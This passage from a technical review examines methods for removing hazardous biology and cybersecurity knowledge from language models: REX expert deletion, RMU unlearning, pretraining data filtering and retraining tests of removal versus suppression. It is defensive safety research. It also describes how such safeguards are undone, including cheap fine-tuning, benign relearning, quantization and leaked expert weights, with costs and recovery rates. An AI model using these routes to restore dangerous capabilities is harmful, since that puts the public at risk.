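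The steering worked fairly well. On biology text, the copies' share of the routing weight rose from 17–27% to 65–76% across the three models. On cybersecurity text, which had much less training data, their share reached 35–47%. The copies also kept some weight on general text, up to 20% in the Intern-S2 biology model.

The word "relocating" is a bit misleading, however. In four of the six cases, including Qwen3.5 and biology, Jin and colleagues set the copies' learning rate to zero during this stage, so the hazardous text trained only the router. The copies kept the weights they had inherited from the originals, apart from a little random noise. In these cases, REX copies the relevant experts and then degrades the originals.

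### Two deletions

Some hazardous knowledge survives in the original experts and in the frozen parts, so REX continues with four more steps.

1. Delete the copies and their router rows from the model, but keep them in storage.
2. Apply a light round of RMU to the remaining experts in three early layers.
3. Put the copies back and post-train the whole model on ordinary instruction data. The result is the full version, for authorized users.
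4. Delete the copies again. What remains is the public version.

The third step is the unusual one. Jin and colleagues reason that the router will keep sending text related to the hazardous subject to the copies, so the second deletion should also remove whatever the model learns from that text during post-training.

These steps take little compute compared with pretraining. For Qwen3.5 and biology, separating the two groups through training took 164 million tokens of hazardous text and 109 million of general text, and post-training took another 250 million tokens.

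### How much of the removal lasted

The biology score of Qwen3.5, originally 83.2%, was 32.4% just before post-training and 42.8% in the public version. Jin and colleagues measure how much of the removal survived with

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{W_{\text{original}} - W_{\text{after}}}{W_{\text{original}} - W_{\text{before}}},$$

where $W$ is the WMDP score, and "before" and "after" refer to post-training. For Qwen3.5 this gives $(83.2 - 42.8)/(83.2 - 32.4) = 40.4/50.8$, or about 80%. For RMU on its own, the share is $4.9/39.1$, or about 13%.

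| Subject and model | Original | REX: before, after | REX: share kept | RMU: before, after | RMU: share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 32.4, 42.8 | 80% | 44.1, 78.3 | 13% |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 33.6, 41.3 | 83% | 29.2, 60.8 | 36% |
| Biology, Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6, 55.0 | 53% | 37.4, 82.0 | 3% |
| Cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 | 57.6 | 28.2, 27.3 | 103% | 27.5, 40.6 | 56% |
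| Cybersecurity, Gemma 4 | 50.8 | 29.4, 34.0 | 79% | 26.8, 35.7 | 63% |
| Cybersecurity, Intern-S2 | 58.9 | 26.3, 29.8 | 89% | 35.7, 51.2 | 33% |

REX ended with a lower score than RMU in all six cases, and lower than the other unlearning methods that had left the models usable. One of those methods raises the loss on hazardous text while continuing to train on ordinary text. It lowered Gemma 4's biology score to 28.6%, below REX's score, but post-training then raised it back to 77.4%.

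The result was weakest for Intern-S2, whose public version scores 55.0% and so keeps about half of the original model's margin over guessing. Intern-S2 and Qwen3.5 had similar scores after the first deletion, so the difference arose later, but the reason is unclear.

The full version performs well enough to be worth having, which was hard to achieve with SGTM. After post-training, the full Qwen3.5 scored 81.7% on biology, against 84.0% for the original model with the same post-training. Across the six cases, the full version scored 2.3 to 6.0 points below the original. The gap between the full and public versions of Qwen3.5 was still 38.9 points after instruction tuning, which provides some of the evidence that GRAM lacks.

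The removal also lowers the public version's general ability. After the same post-training, the public Qwen3.5 with biology removed scored 78.7% on MMLU and the original scored 82.2%, with much of the loss in neighbouring biology and health subjects. Jin and colleagues say in their summary that MMLU changes by less than 3 points, but that figure compares the model with and without the copies just before post-training. At that stage, the public version scored 5.2 points below the original model.

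### What the deletion itself removed

The same summary attributes a 48.4-point drop in Qwen3.5's biology score to the deletion. The score was 80.8% with the copies and 32.4% without them, but both were measured after the RMU cleanup had suppressed the subject everywhere else. Before the cleanup, deleting the copies lowered the score only from 81.8% to 62.9%. RMU accounted for the further 30.5-point drop to 32.4%.

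Gemma 4 depended on the cleanup even more. Deletion alone removed very little, lowering its biology score from 76.2% to 70.2% and its cybersecurity score from 49.6% to 48.1%.

Jin and colleagues also applied the same cleanup to the original Qwen3.5, without copying or deletion, and got 41.6%. By that comparison, the rest of REX improved the score before post-training by about 9 points.

A control experiment on Intern-S2 and biology indicates that deleting the copies removes something specific. The researchers took the model as it stood before the cleanup and deleted randomly chosen original experts, as many per layer as there were copies, while leaving the copies in place. The biology score averaged 78.9% over five random draws, almost the same as the 79.4% before deletion. Deleting the copies instead gave 64.3%, so the lower score isn't just the result of a smaller network. The two kinds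 of deletion gave nearly identical MMLU scores (82.4% and 82.3%).

The test is fairly easy to pass, though, because a random expert probably has little to do with biology. Deleting the experts that REX copies, with no further training, would have shown how much REX's training adds to simple pruning. Jin and colleagues say zeroing those experts damages general ability but don't report the scores.

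Another experiment on the same model left out parts of the training. After deletion, the model scored 68.4% with gradient masking alone and 64.3% with the full method. But deletion lowered the score by similar amounts, 15.8 points with masking alone and 15.1 with the full method. The extra parts of REX made the model somewhat worse at biology with or without the copies, rather than making deletion remove more. That is an advantage in the public version and a slight drawback in the full one.

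It is also hard to tell what knowledge the remaining experts still contain. Unlearning can leave an expert's knowledge intact and redirect text to other experts, a problem that SEUF was designed to prevent and that *GRIP* (2026) also describes. REX freezes the router during its RMU step, which makes this less likely at that point, but the earlier training changes the router a great deal, and all the original experts stay in the public file. A low score right after deletion could mean that an expert has lost its biology knowledge or that the router now seldom picks it.

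### Fine-tuning without the copies

The 42.8% for Qwen3.5 comes from training that the developer did with the copies in place, before deleting them. It is not a recovery result, meaning the score that the public version reaches after someone else fine-tunes it, because a downloader doesn't have the copies.

One control experiment comes much closer to the downloader's situation. After the first deletion and the cleanup, Jin and colleagues post-trained the model on the same 250 million tokens without putting the copies back. The table shows the biology scores.

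| Model | Deletion alone | Deletion and RMU | Then fine-tuned without the copies | RMU only, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 63.0 | 78.8 |
| Intern-S2 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 64.6 | 81.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 70.2 | 33.6 | 55.7 | 71.5 |

In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning returned the score almost exactly to its level after deletion alone. The training probably undid the RMU cleanup but not the deletion's effect. The share of the removal kept fell from 80% to 40% for Qwen3.5 and from 53% to 35% for Intern-S2, while Gemma 4 kept about half. In cybersecurity, all three models kept over 70%, so the cleanup was more durable there.

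This result is much less impressive than 42.8%, but it is the clearest evidence for structural removal. The models in the last column had the same cleanup and fine-tuning but no deletion. They ended about 16 points higher on biology in all three cases, and 2 to 9 points higher on cybersecurity. Deleting the experts gave protection that ordinary fine-tuning didn't reverse, in models that people actually use.

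The comparison with RMU in the earlier table also overstates REX's advantage, because it assumes that a developer unlearns first and post-trains second. A developer who knows that post-training undoes RMU would presumably run RMU last and release a Qwen3.5 that scores around 44%, close to the REX version. REX's advantage would then appear only after someone downloads the model, where the relevant figures are 63.0% and 78.8%. Unlike TAR, none of the nine methods in the comparison was built to resist tampering.

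It is not obvious why keeping the copies during post-training helps so much. Jin and colleagues attribute it to the router, which sends text on the target subject to the copies. But they had removed the life-science parts from the post-training data, so the router should have had little biology to send. Perhaps post-training has less to repair when the copies are present, because the full model already handles such text well. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

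The missing life-science data also limits what the recovery figures can show. Qwen3.5's biology score rose by about 31 points although none of the training data was chosen to teach biology. Someone trying to restore the capability would use text on the subject. The recovery tests of GRAM and SGTM used such text, but no test of REX did. The cybersecurity models went through the same general training, also without any hazardous cybersecurity data. For REX, 63.0% is best read as a score that a careless user might reach by accident. A deliberate attacker would probably do better, but nobody has measured how quickly.

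Jin and colleagues also did not fine-tune the public version, which scores 42.8%. Because that version went through post-training with the copies present, it might resist further training better or worse than the model in the control experiment. A developer considering REX for an open-weight release would first want to see the public version fine-tuned on hazardous data and compared with a model that never learned the subject.

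### If the deleted experts leak

The original versions of all three test models are already public, so a restricted version of any of them would not protect anyone. REX could be useful for a model whose full weights have never left the developer, but even then the restriction lasts only as long as the copies stay secret.

Putting the copies back raised the biology score of the cleaned Qwen3.5 from 32.4% to 80.8% without any training. After post-training, the score is 42.8% without the copies and 81.7% with them. The public version and the copies come from the same training run and share a router, so they work together without adjustment. Someone who obtained the copies could restore the hazardous knowledge without having any hazardous text or the skill to train a model on it.

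The copies are also small. REX adds eight experts to the 256 already in each layer of Qwen3.5. Even if all of the model's 35 billion parameters were in its experts, the copies would have only

$$35 \text{ billion} \times \frac{8}{256} \approx 1.1 \text{ billion}$$

parameters. They would take up roughly 2 GB at 16 bits per parameter, compared with about 70 GB for the full model. A theft of the full model would do the same harm, but 2 GB is easier to copy unnoticed and easier to pass around afterwards.

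A developer can reduce this risk by running the full version only on its own computers, so that a vetted laboratory can use the capability without holding the file. A developer who wants only a public version can destroy the copies after the final deletion. The copies can then no longer leak, but the developer also loses the full version, which was one of the main reasons to choose REX over unlearning the subject.

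## The case for filtering the training data

A developer who filters the training data has no deleted experts to guard, because no version of the model ever learned the subject. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the training data for gpt-oss, and the makers of some open biological models have left out virus data. Researchers also use filtered models to judge every other way of removing a capability.

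### Why a filtered model is the yardstick

A variant that scores badly on a hazardous subject may lack the knowledge, or may still hold it in a form that the test doesn't bring out. Researchers can get some way towards telling these apart by comparing the variant with a model that never saw the hazardous text and so has nothing to hide. They train both on that text and record how much of it each needs to reach the level of an unrestricted model. If $T$ is the number of tokens needed, the ratio

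$$R = \frac{T_{\text{variant}}}{T_{\text{filtered}}}$$

is close to 1 when the removal was as good as never teaching the subject. A ratio well below 1 suggests that some of the knowledge was still there. In the Wikipedia test of SGTM, measured against the strict filter, the ratio was 1 for SGTM and about 0.14 for RMU.

Lee and colleagues used the same standard. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that they trained a new model on the outputs of an unlearned one and found that the new model could match one trained only on benign data.

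The yardstick also limits what we can expect from removal. A model trained without virology papers still has knowledge of ordinary biology and can learn virology later, much as a biology student can. A method that only removes knowledge is unlikely to do better than that. Real filtered models only approximate a model trained without those papers, since every filter misses some text.

### A keyword screen and a classifier

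*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), gives the most detailed public account of a filter. They wanted a 6.9-billion-parameter model without the biology knowledge that WMDP tests for. Their full pipeline has two stages.

1. Search every document for a list of 6,178 scientific terms, and keep any document that contains fewer than two of them. A language model drew up the list from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology, and the researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers.
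2. Run a classifier on the remaining documents, and discard those that score above a chosen threshold. The classifier is a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents.

The keyword search takes very little computing, and about 92% of the pretraining documents passed it and needed no further check. The most compute-intensive version of the pipeline added only 0.83% to the computing needed to train the model.

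Two numbers describe a filter's errors:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{hazardous documents flagged}}{\text{all hazardous documents}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{hazardous documents flagged}}{\text{all documents flagged}}.$$

On a test collection of scientific papers and web pages, the keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous documents (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous (its precision). Over a third of the test collection was hazardous. The share is far smaller on the open web, so the precision there was probably even lower.

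O'Brien and colleagues accepted this because they would rather discard too much than too little. They used the keyword list alone to filter the pretraining data of their two main filtered models, which removed 8.42% of the documents, about 34 million. The two models differ only in how the researchers filtered the last 50 billion tokens of training text, which contained more scientific papers. The "strong" filter again used keywords alone and discarded 9.36% of the documents. The "weak" filter added the classifier and discarded 4.96%. Every model, filtered or not, trained on 550 billion tokens.

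A classifier that does well on a test collection can still make a poor filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, compared six ways of spotting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining corpus. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Chen and colleagues tried running the small model first and using the large one as a second check, but a model trained on text filtered this way did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspect the test collection was at fault, because language models had written its documents, which may not have resembled real web pages. They eventually used the small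 classifier alone.

### What the filtered models did not know

WMDP turned out to be easy to game. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. Three other language models scored 50% to 55% when shown the answer options without the question. The researchers therefore also reported results on the 868 questions that at least one of those three models got wrong. In a third version, they never show the model the options together and instead check which answer it assigns the highest probability.

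| Model | All biology questions | Harder to guess | Options not shown | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53 | 43 | 36 | 45 | 56 |
| Strong filter | 40 | 35 | 24 | 43 | 56 |
| Weak filter | 41 | 34 | 27 | 45 | 58 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they weren't shown the answer options, and somewhat better when they were, perhaps because the wording still gave hints. General ability hardly changed. Extra practice on multiple-choice questions raised the biology scores of the filtered and unfiltered models by the same two points, so the filtered models' low scores weren't due to unfamiliarity with the format.

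Anthropic's result was smaller. Filtering lowered the WMDP score of a medium-sized model from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on general knowledge, code or prose. Chen and colleagues report this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of the score above guessing:

$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33.$$

By the same measure, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 46% of the knowledge. The unfiltered Anthropic model was barely better than guessing, so filtering had little knowledge to remove. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what filtering would do to a capable model. Chen and colleagues also left for later work the question of whether fine-tuning could recover the knowledge.

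### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

*Deep Ignorance* is best known for testing whether fine-tuning can restore knowledge that was filtered out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on text related to biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than in any earlier study they knew of. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that diverts a model's activations on hazardous text from their usual course. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with such safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

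This is a big improvement on the several hundred steps that other defences have withstood under outside attack. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it is still modest in absolute terms, because anyone able to run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing for one such run costs about $50, provided the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to obtain than the computing. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, even though they deal with relatively harmless material.

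In a press release from the University of Oxford (2025), co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. But O'Brien, the lead author, later wrote in a forum post that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, and worried that companies were treating it as a robust solution. O'Brien's view fits the evidence better, partly because of what happened when the researchers put the missing knowledge in the prompt.

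The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, unless the researchers had also applied circuit breaking. No combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. This matters less if the attacker can easily find the text with a search engine, since they could then read it without the model.

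O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false information about biological threats, to see whether this would work better than leaving them ignorant. At best, it made the models slightly slower to learn the real facts, and it often raised their test scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology text taught the models to spot plausible answers.

Filtering seems to work for knowledge and much less well for behaviour. When other groups filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise fact comes from a few documents, so a filter can catch most of them, whereas a model doesn't need any particular document to learn to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. This is a guess, but it would explain why biology has been a good target for filtering.

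### Filtering words instead of documents

A page about genetically modified crops may contain one passage on hepatitis vaccines. The filters described so far keep or discard the whole page. Rathi and Radford instead label individual tokens and filter only the labelled ones. In one version, the model still reads these tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the other, they replace the tokens with a placeholder. Their models were too small to have dangerous skills, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in for the forget set and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep.

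For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to ability in biology than filtering documents. The researchers measured the effect of filtering as a slowdown, which is the computing used to train the filtered model divided by the computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. This is roughly the inverse of GRAM's compute ratio. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size they trained, the slowdown was about 30 when they filtered documents and more than 7,000 when they replaced tokens. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

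The slowdown increased with size across models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which is encouraging for a developer who has to decide about a large model based on small experiments. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their models on medical text until the models matched an unfiltered one. At the largest size, undoing the token-replacement filter took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU. Undoing the document filter took only 1.5 times as much, far less than the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. This difference may have several causes, since the two studies used different subjects, model sizes and unlearning methods. A likely one is that O'Brien and colleagues set their filter to catch nearly everything, while Rathi and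 Radford chose a threshold that balanced misses against false alarms.

When the researchers randomly flipped some of the token labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, and a large model can still learn the subjects it should keep from the remaining data. However, aggressive filtering lowered performance in all areas at every model size they tested.

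After refusal training, the token-replacement model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals elsewhere. This was unexpected, because a model that lacks medical knowledge might not recognize medical questions well enough to learn to refuse them. Rathi and Radford think the token-replacement model had learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

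### Viral proteins and the $80 recovery

Developers of biological models rely on filtering more than most developers do. These models train on protein or genome sequences instead of ordinary text. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes filtering as the safeguard that developers of such models depend on. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), some developers have also cited filtering to justify releasing weights.

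Maiwald and colleagues, many of them at AISI, published the most thorough test of this safeguard in October 2026. They trained models from scratch using the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and an ESM-2 model learns by filling in hidden ones. The models had 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million or 3 billion parameters, and each trained on about 315 billion tokens. The researchers compared models trained on unfiltered data with models trained without one of four sets of proteins, each contained in the next larger set.

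| Filter | Proteins removed | Number removed | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.8% |
| Tier 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.9% |
| Tier 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.3% |
| Tier 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.1% |

The researchers used three tests. The first was the training task itself, on proteins the models had not seen. In the second, a model ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the researchers compared its ranking with laboratory measurements. In the third, they checked how well a model's internal activity showed which parts far apart in a protein's sequence touch each other when the protein folds.

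The table shows how the tier 1 models differed from unfiltered ones on viral proteins. Higher loss and lower correlation both mean worse performance.

| Parameters | Increase in loss (nats) | Change in correlation with measured mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

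A loss increase of 0.173 nats means the filtered model gives the correct amino acid about 16% less probability on average, since $e^{-0.173} \approx 0.84$. The changes in correlation are statistically significant only for the two largest models. In the third test, precision on viral proteins fell by 1.6 points at 150 million parameters and 2.8 points at 3 billion.

Filtering had little effect on non-viral proteins. The loss on them stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's at every size, and precision in the third test rose slightly in the two largest models. The effect on viral proteins grew with model size, as it did for Rathi and Radford, because the unfiltered models improved faster on viruses than the filtered ones. From 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071 for tier 1 models. On non-viral mutations,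 it rose by about 0.23 for both.

Wider filters worked better, but with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, tier 0 removed 42 times as many proteins as tier 3 and raised the loss on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much.

These averages combine very different results for different virus families. Retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models predicted best, accounted for about three quarters of the increase in loss in the largest tier 1 model. For the family that includes influenza, filtering barely changed the predictions of mutation effects. An average over all viruses is therefore a poor guide to how far a filter restricts a model on any particular pathogen.

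Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had withheld, and counted a model as recovered once its average score reached that of an unfiltered model of the same size. Models of every size recovered, both on the training task and at predicting the effects of mutations. The most expensive case, the training task at 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor and cost $47 to $79. Recovery slightly worsened the models' performance on non-viral proteins.

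Pretraining a model of this size takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the recovery needed at most roughly

$$\frac{2.4 \times 10^{19}}{6 \times (3 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.15 \times 10^{11})} \approx 0.4\%$$

of the original computing. This is low because an attacker doesn't have to repeat the pretraining. The filtered model already knows how proteins work in general, and the attacker pays only to teach it the missing part, which was less than 1% of the data. Filtering protects well only if the missing part is large or hard to obtain. For viral proteins it is neither, since most of the sequences are in public databases.

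Larger models did need more fine-tuning to recover, even as a share of their pretraining tokens. They learned faster from each step but had more to catch up on. Rathi and Radford had found that this share fell as their language models grew, and nobody has explained the difference.

The study is a limited guide to actual danger. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and they stopped well before the original ESM-2 did, while the effect of filtering was still growing, so longer training might have strengthened it. The tests also measure skill at predicting viral proteins, and there is no benchmark yet for converting that skill into a risk of harm. Even so, developers can no longer cite filtering alone as a reason an open protein model is safe to release. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary.

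### What filtering asks of a developer

A developer who wants several filtered variants has to pretrain each one separately. One training run for the *Deep Ignorance* model took about 15,600 processor-hours, or five days on 128 high-end graphics processors, and a frontier model takes far more. Stella Biderman, another coauthor, told Fortune (2025) that the expense keeps most academic and nonprofit groups from doing such research, and that the large companies can afford it but say very little about their pretraining. Several of these companies have mentioned filtering for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

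The expense is a much weaker objection for a developer who wants only a public version, since that developer would pretrain one model anyway and the filter adds less than 1% to the cost.

Labelling errors are harder to work around, because they last for the whole training run. Documents that the filter misses are the main reason to prefer SGTM or GRAM. False alarms remove useful knowledge, and standard benchmarks may not reveal the loss. O'Brien and colleagues discarded 34 million documents, which must have included a great deal of ordinary medicine and biology. The researchers expect better classifiers to reduce this waste.

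Filtering also leaves vetted users, such as a biosecurity laboratory, without a full version of the model. Two partial remedies avoid a second pretraining run. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer who hosts the model could make use of its weakness by connecting it to a database of hazardous knowledge only when a trusted user is asking. Rathi and Radford suggest producing the full version by training the filtered model further on the missing text, which they argue would be reasonably efficient for the developer and still quite expensive for an attacker. The protein results make it doubtful that this training would be expensive for an attacker who can get the same text.

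## Is the capability gone or only hidden?

A model trained on filtered data never learned the subject it fails on. A model changed after training, by unlearning or by deleting some of its parts, did learn the subject, and a low test score doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden. If it is gone, an attacker has to find text on the subject and retrain the model on it. If it is only hidden, a little training on other text might bring it back, including details the attacker could never have found.

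### Removal and suppression

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by imagining that the answer to a question had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949, and a developer trained a model on text with that date and then made the model unlearn it. If unlearning removes the date, the final weights should be the same whichever year the model had learned, apart from the usual randomness of training. If someone could tell from the weights which year it was, the information would still be there.

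In symbols, let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Removal means that

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Suppression covers the remaining cases, in which the model no longer gives the answer but its weights still carry information about it.

The definition only works for facts that nobody could guess. For example, a model that knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out most dates without having learned the right one.

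### The retraining test

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment. They collect facts that the original model knows and that can't be inferred from one another. They make the model unlearn all of them, retrain it on four fifths, and test it on the remaining fifth. The retraining data don't contain the answers to the test questions, so if the model can now answer them, the answers must still have been in its weights.

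In this example with invented numbers, a developer makes two variants of a model unlearn 1,000 facts, retrains each variant on 800 of them, and tests it on the other 200 with four-option questions.

| Model | Score on the 200 facts before retraining | After retraining on the other 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 70% |
| Variant A | 27% | 66% |
| Variant B | 27% | 29% |
| A model that never learned any of the facts | 25% | 28% |

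The two variants look the same at release. The last row shows that retraining by itself adds about three points, perhaps because it gives the model practice with the question format. Variant A gained 39 points, so it must have held most of the facts all along, while Variant B may have lost them.

Retraining can have this effect because unlearning tends to suppress a subject as a whole, so training that lifts the suppression for 800 facts also lifts it for the other 200.

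Recovery time is hard to interpret without pretraining a filtered model for comparison. The retraining test works on any unlearned model, as long as the facts are independent.

### Most of the unlearned facts came back

Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B with four sets of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, questions from WMDP without the ones that overlap, and randomly generated birthdays. In each case they retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157. They tried RMU, a method that raises the loss on the forget set directly, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. Their measure was

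$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{test score of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{test score of the original model after retraining}}.$$

Among variants that kept nearly all their other abilities, the recovery rate for facts learned in pretraining was at least 88% with every method. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When the researchers applied RMU so heavily that the model's score on knowledge it should have kept fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the dates.

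The recovery rate slightly overstates the attacker's success because it includes correct guesses. Variant B in the example has a rate of 41% although it recovered almost nothing. Subtracting the 25 points earned by guessing from each score before calculating the rate would give 9% for Variant B and 91% for Variant A. A rate of 88% is still far too high to be the result of guessing.

A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after retraining, so the training facts gave it very little information about the test facts. The researchers then taught the birthdays to a model by fine-tuning and made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods but remained high for RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to erase. Many unlearning benchmarks add facts by fine-tuning and then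 remove them, so good results on them may be weak evidence that a method can remove virology knowledge a model picked up in pretraining.

In another check, the researchers built a model to hide some birthdays while still giving similar ones. It scored 35% on the hidden birthdays, and retraining quickly raised this to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden knowledge even when the hiding is quite selective, at least in this artificial case.

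A model that passes the test may still contain hidden knowledge. If unlearning concealed each fact in a different part of the network, recovering some facts might not recover the rest. The test also requires separate facts, and Deeb and Roger point out that a skill such as coding doesn't divide into independent pieces. The test therefore can't be applied to much of offensive hacking.

### Recovery from harmless text

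Fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge even when the training text leaves it out. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) taught a model the Harry Potter novels, made it unlearn them, and then fine-tuned it on excerpts that never mentioned Hermione Granger. Before this fine-tuning, the unlearned model answered "Emily" when asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. Afterwards, it named Hermione. In this test and a similar one with invented authors, the model produced the missing name more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after deeper unlearning.

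They also made models unlearn the hazardous material behind WMDP, and then trained them on general background that didn't answer the test questions. In one published example, a judge model scored replies to a question about influenza by how relevant they were. The reply scored 8 before unlearning, 1 after it, and 8 again after retraining. A relevant reply may still be wrong or useless.

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) fine-tuned models on ordinary web text that was not chosen for any connection to the subject. They tested RMU and LLMU, a method that raises the loss on the forget set, on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuning took about 20 minutes on one GPU. The table gives WMDP scores in percent.

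| Model and method | Biology: original, unlearned, fine-tuned | Cybersecurity: original, unlearned, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3, 18.5, 66.2 | 42.0, 14.3, 41.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3, 14.6, 65.7 | 42.0, 10.6, 41.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LLMU | 71.0, 3.0, 72.7 | 46.6, 1.0, 47.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU | 71.0, 10.8, 72.0 | 46.6, 6.0, 46.8 |

The unlearned models scored below the 25% expected from guessing because they often gave no valid answer. When the LLMU version of Llama answered a biology question, it was right 59.4% of the time. Doshi and Stickland conclude that these methods teach the model a filter that blocks hazardous questions, without removing the underlying information.

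The experiment included no model that had never learned the subject, so in principle the web text could have taught some of the answers. But it is hard to believe that such a short run taught enough to explain the rise from 3.0% to 72.7%. In the later *Deep Ignorance* experiments, which come close to the missing comparison, training the filtered models on encyclopedia text did not change their biology scores. By the same reasoning, the RMU cleanup in REX had mostly hidden Qwen3.5's remaining biology knowledge rather than removed it, because training on instruction data without any life science brought it back.

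In one case, unlearned knowledge came back without any training. Fan and colleagues took a model that had unlearned a set of books with NPO and compressed it by storing each weight less precisely. Its score for knowledge of the books rose from 2.1 to 30.3. Rounding the weights can't add knowledge of the books, so the model must still have contained some of it. But the same compression made no difference to their models that had unlearned WMDP biology, so it doesn't always undo unlearning.

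### Shared subject or shared sentence form

Researchers disagree about why harmless text has this effect. The benchmark study *BLUR* (2025) compared retraining on texts that were closely related, loosely related or unrelated to the unlearned material, and found that closer texts restored more of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of that difference to how the comparison was designed. The related texts were longer, so models retrained on them received more training steps. Recovery was also measured only at the end of each run, when it may already have passed its peak. With equal training and repeated measurement, most of the difference disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text restored about as much as text about the characters did.

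Yoon and colleagues think that the form of the retraining sentences matters more than their subject. They made a model unlearn ten invented authors, then tried to recover the authors' full names by retraining it on either other questions about the same authors or questions asking for the full names of different authors. The questions about different authors consistently brought back more of the names, and with one unlearning method the questions about the same authors brought back none. Yoon and colleagues propose rewriting the forget set in many sentence forms before unlearning, which made the forgetting more durable and did less damage to the rest of the model.

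The main experiment adds its facts by fine-tuning, so the caution about the birthdays applies here too. But the result may help explain why the retraining test works so well, since that test's training and test questions share a format. The shared format doesn't weaken the test, because practice with a format can't teach a model when a particular event happened, and the original model used to calculate the recovery rate gets the same practice.

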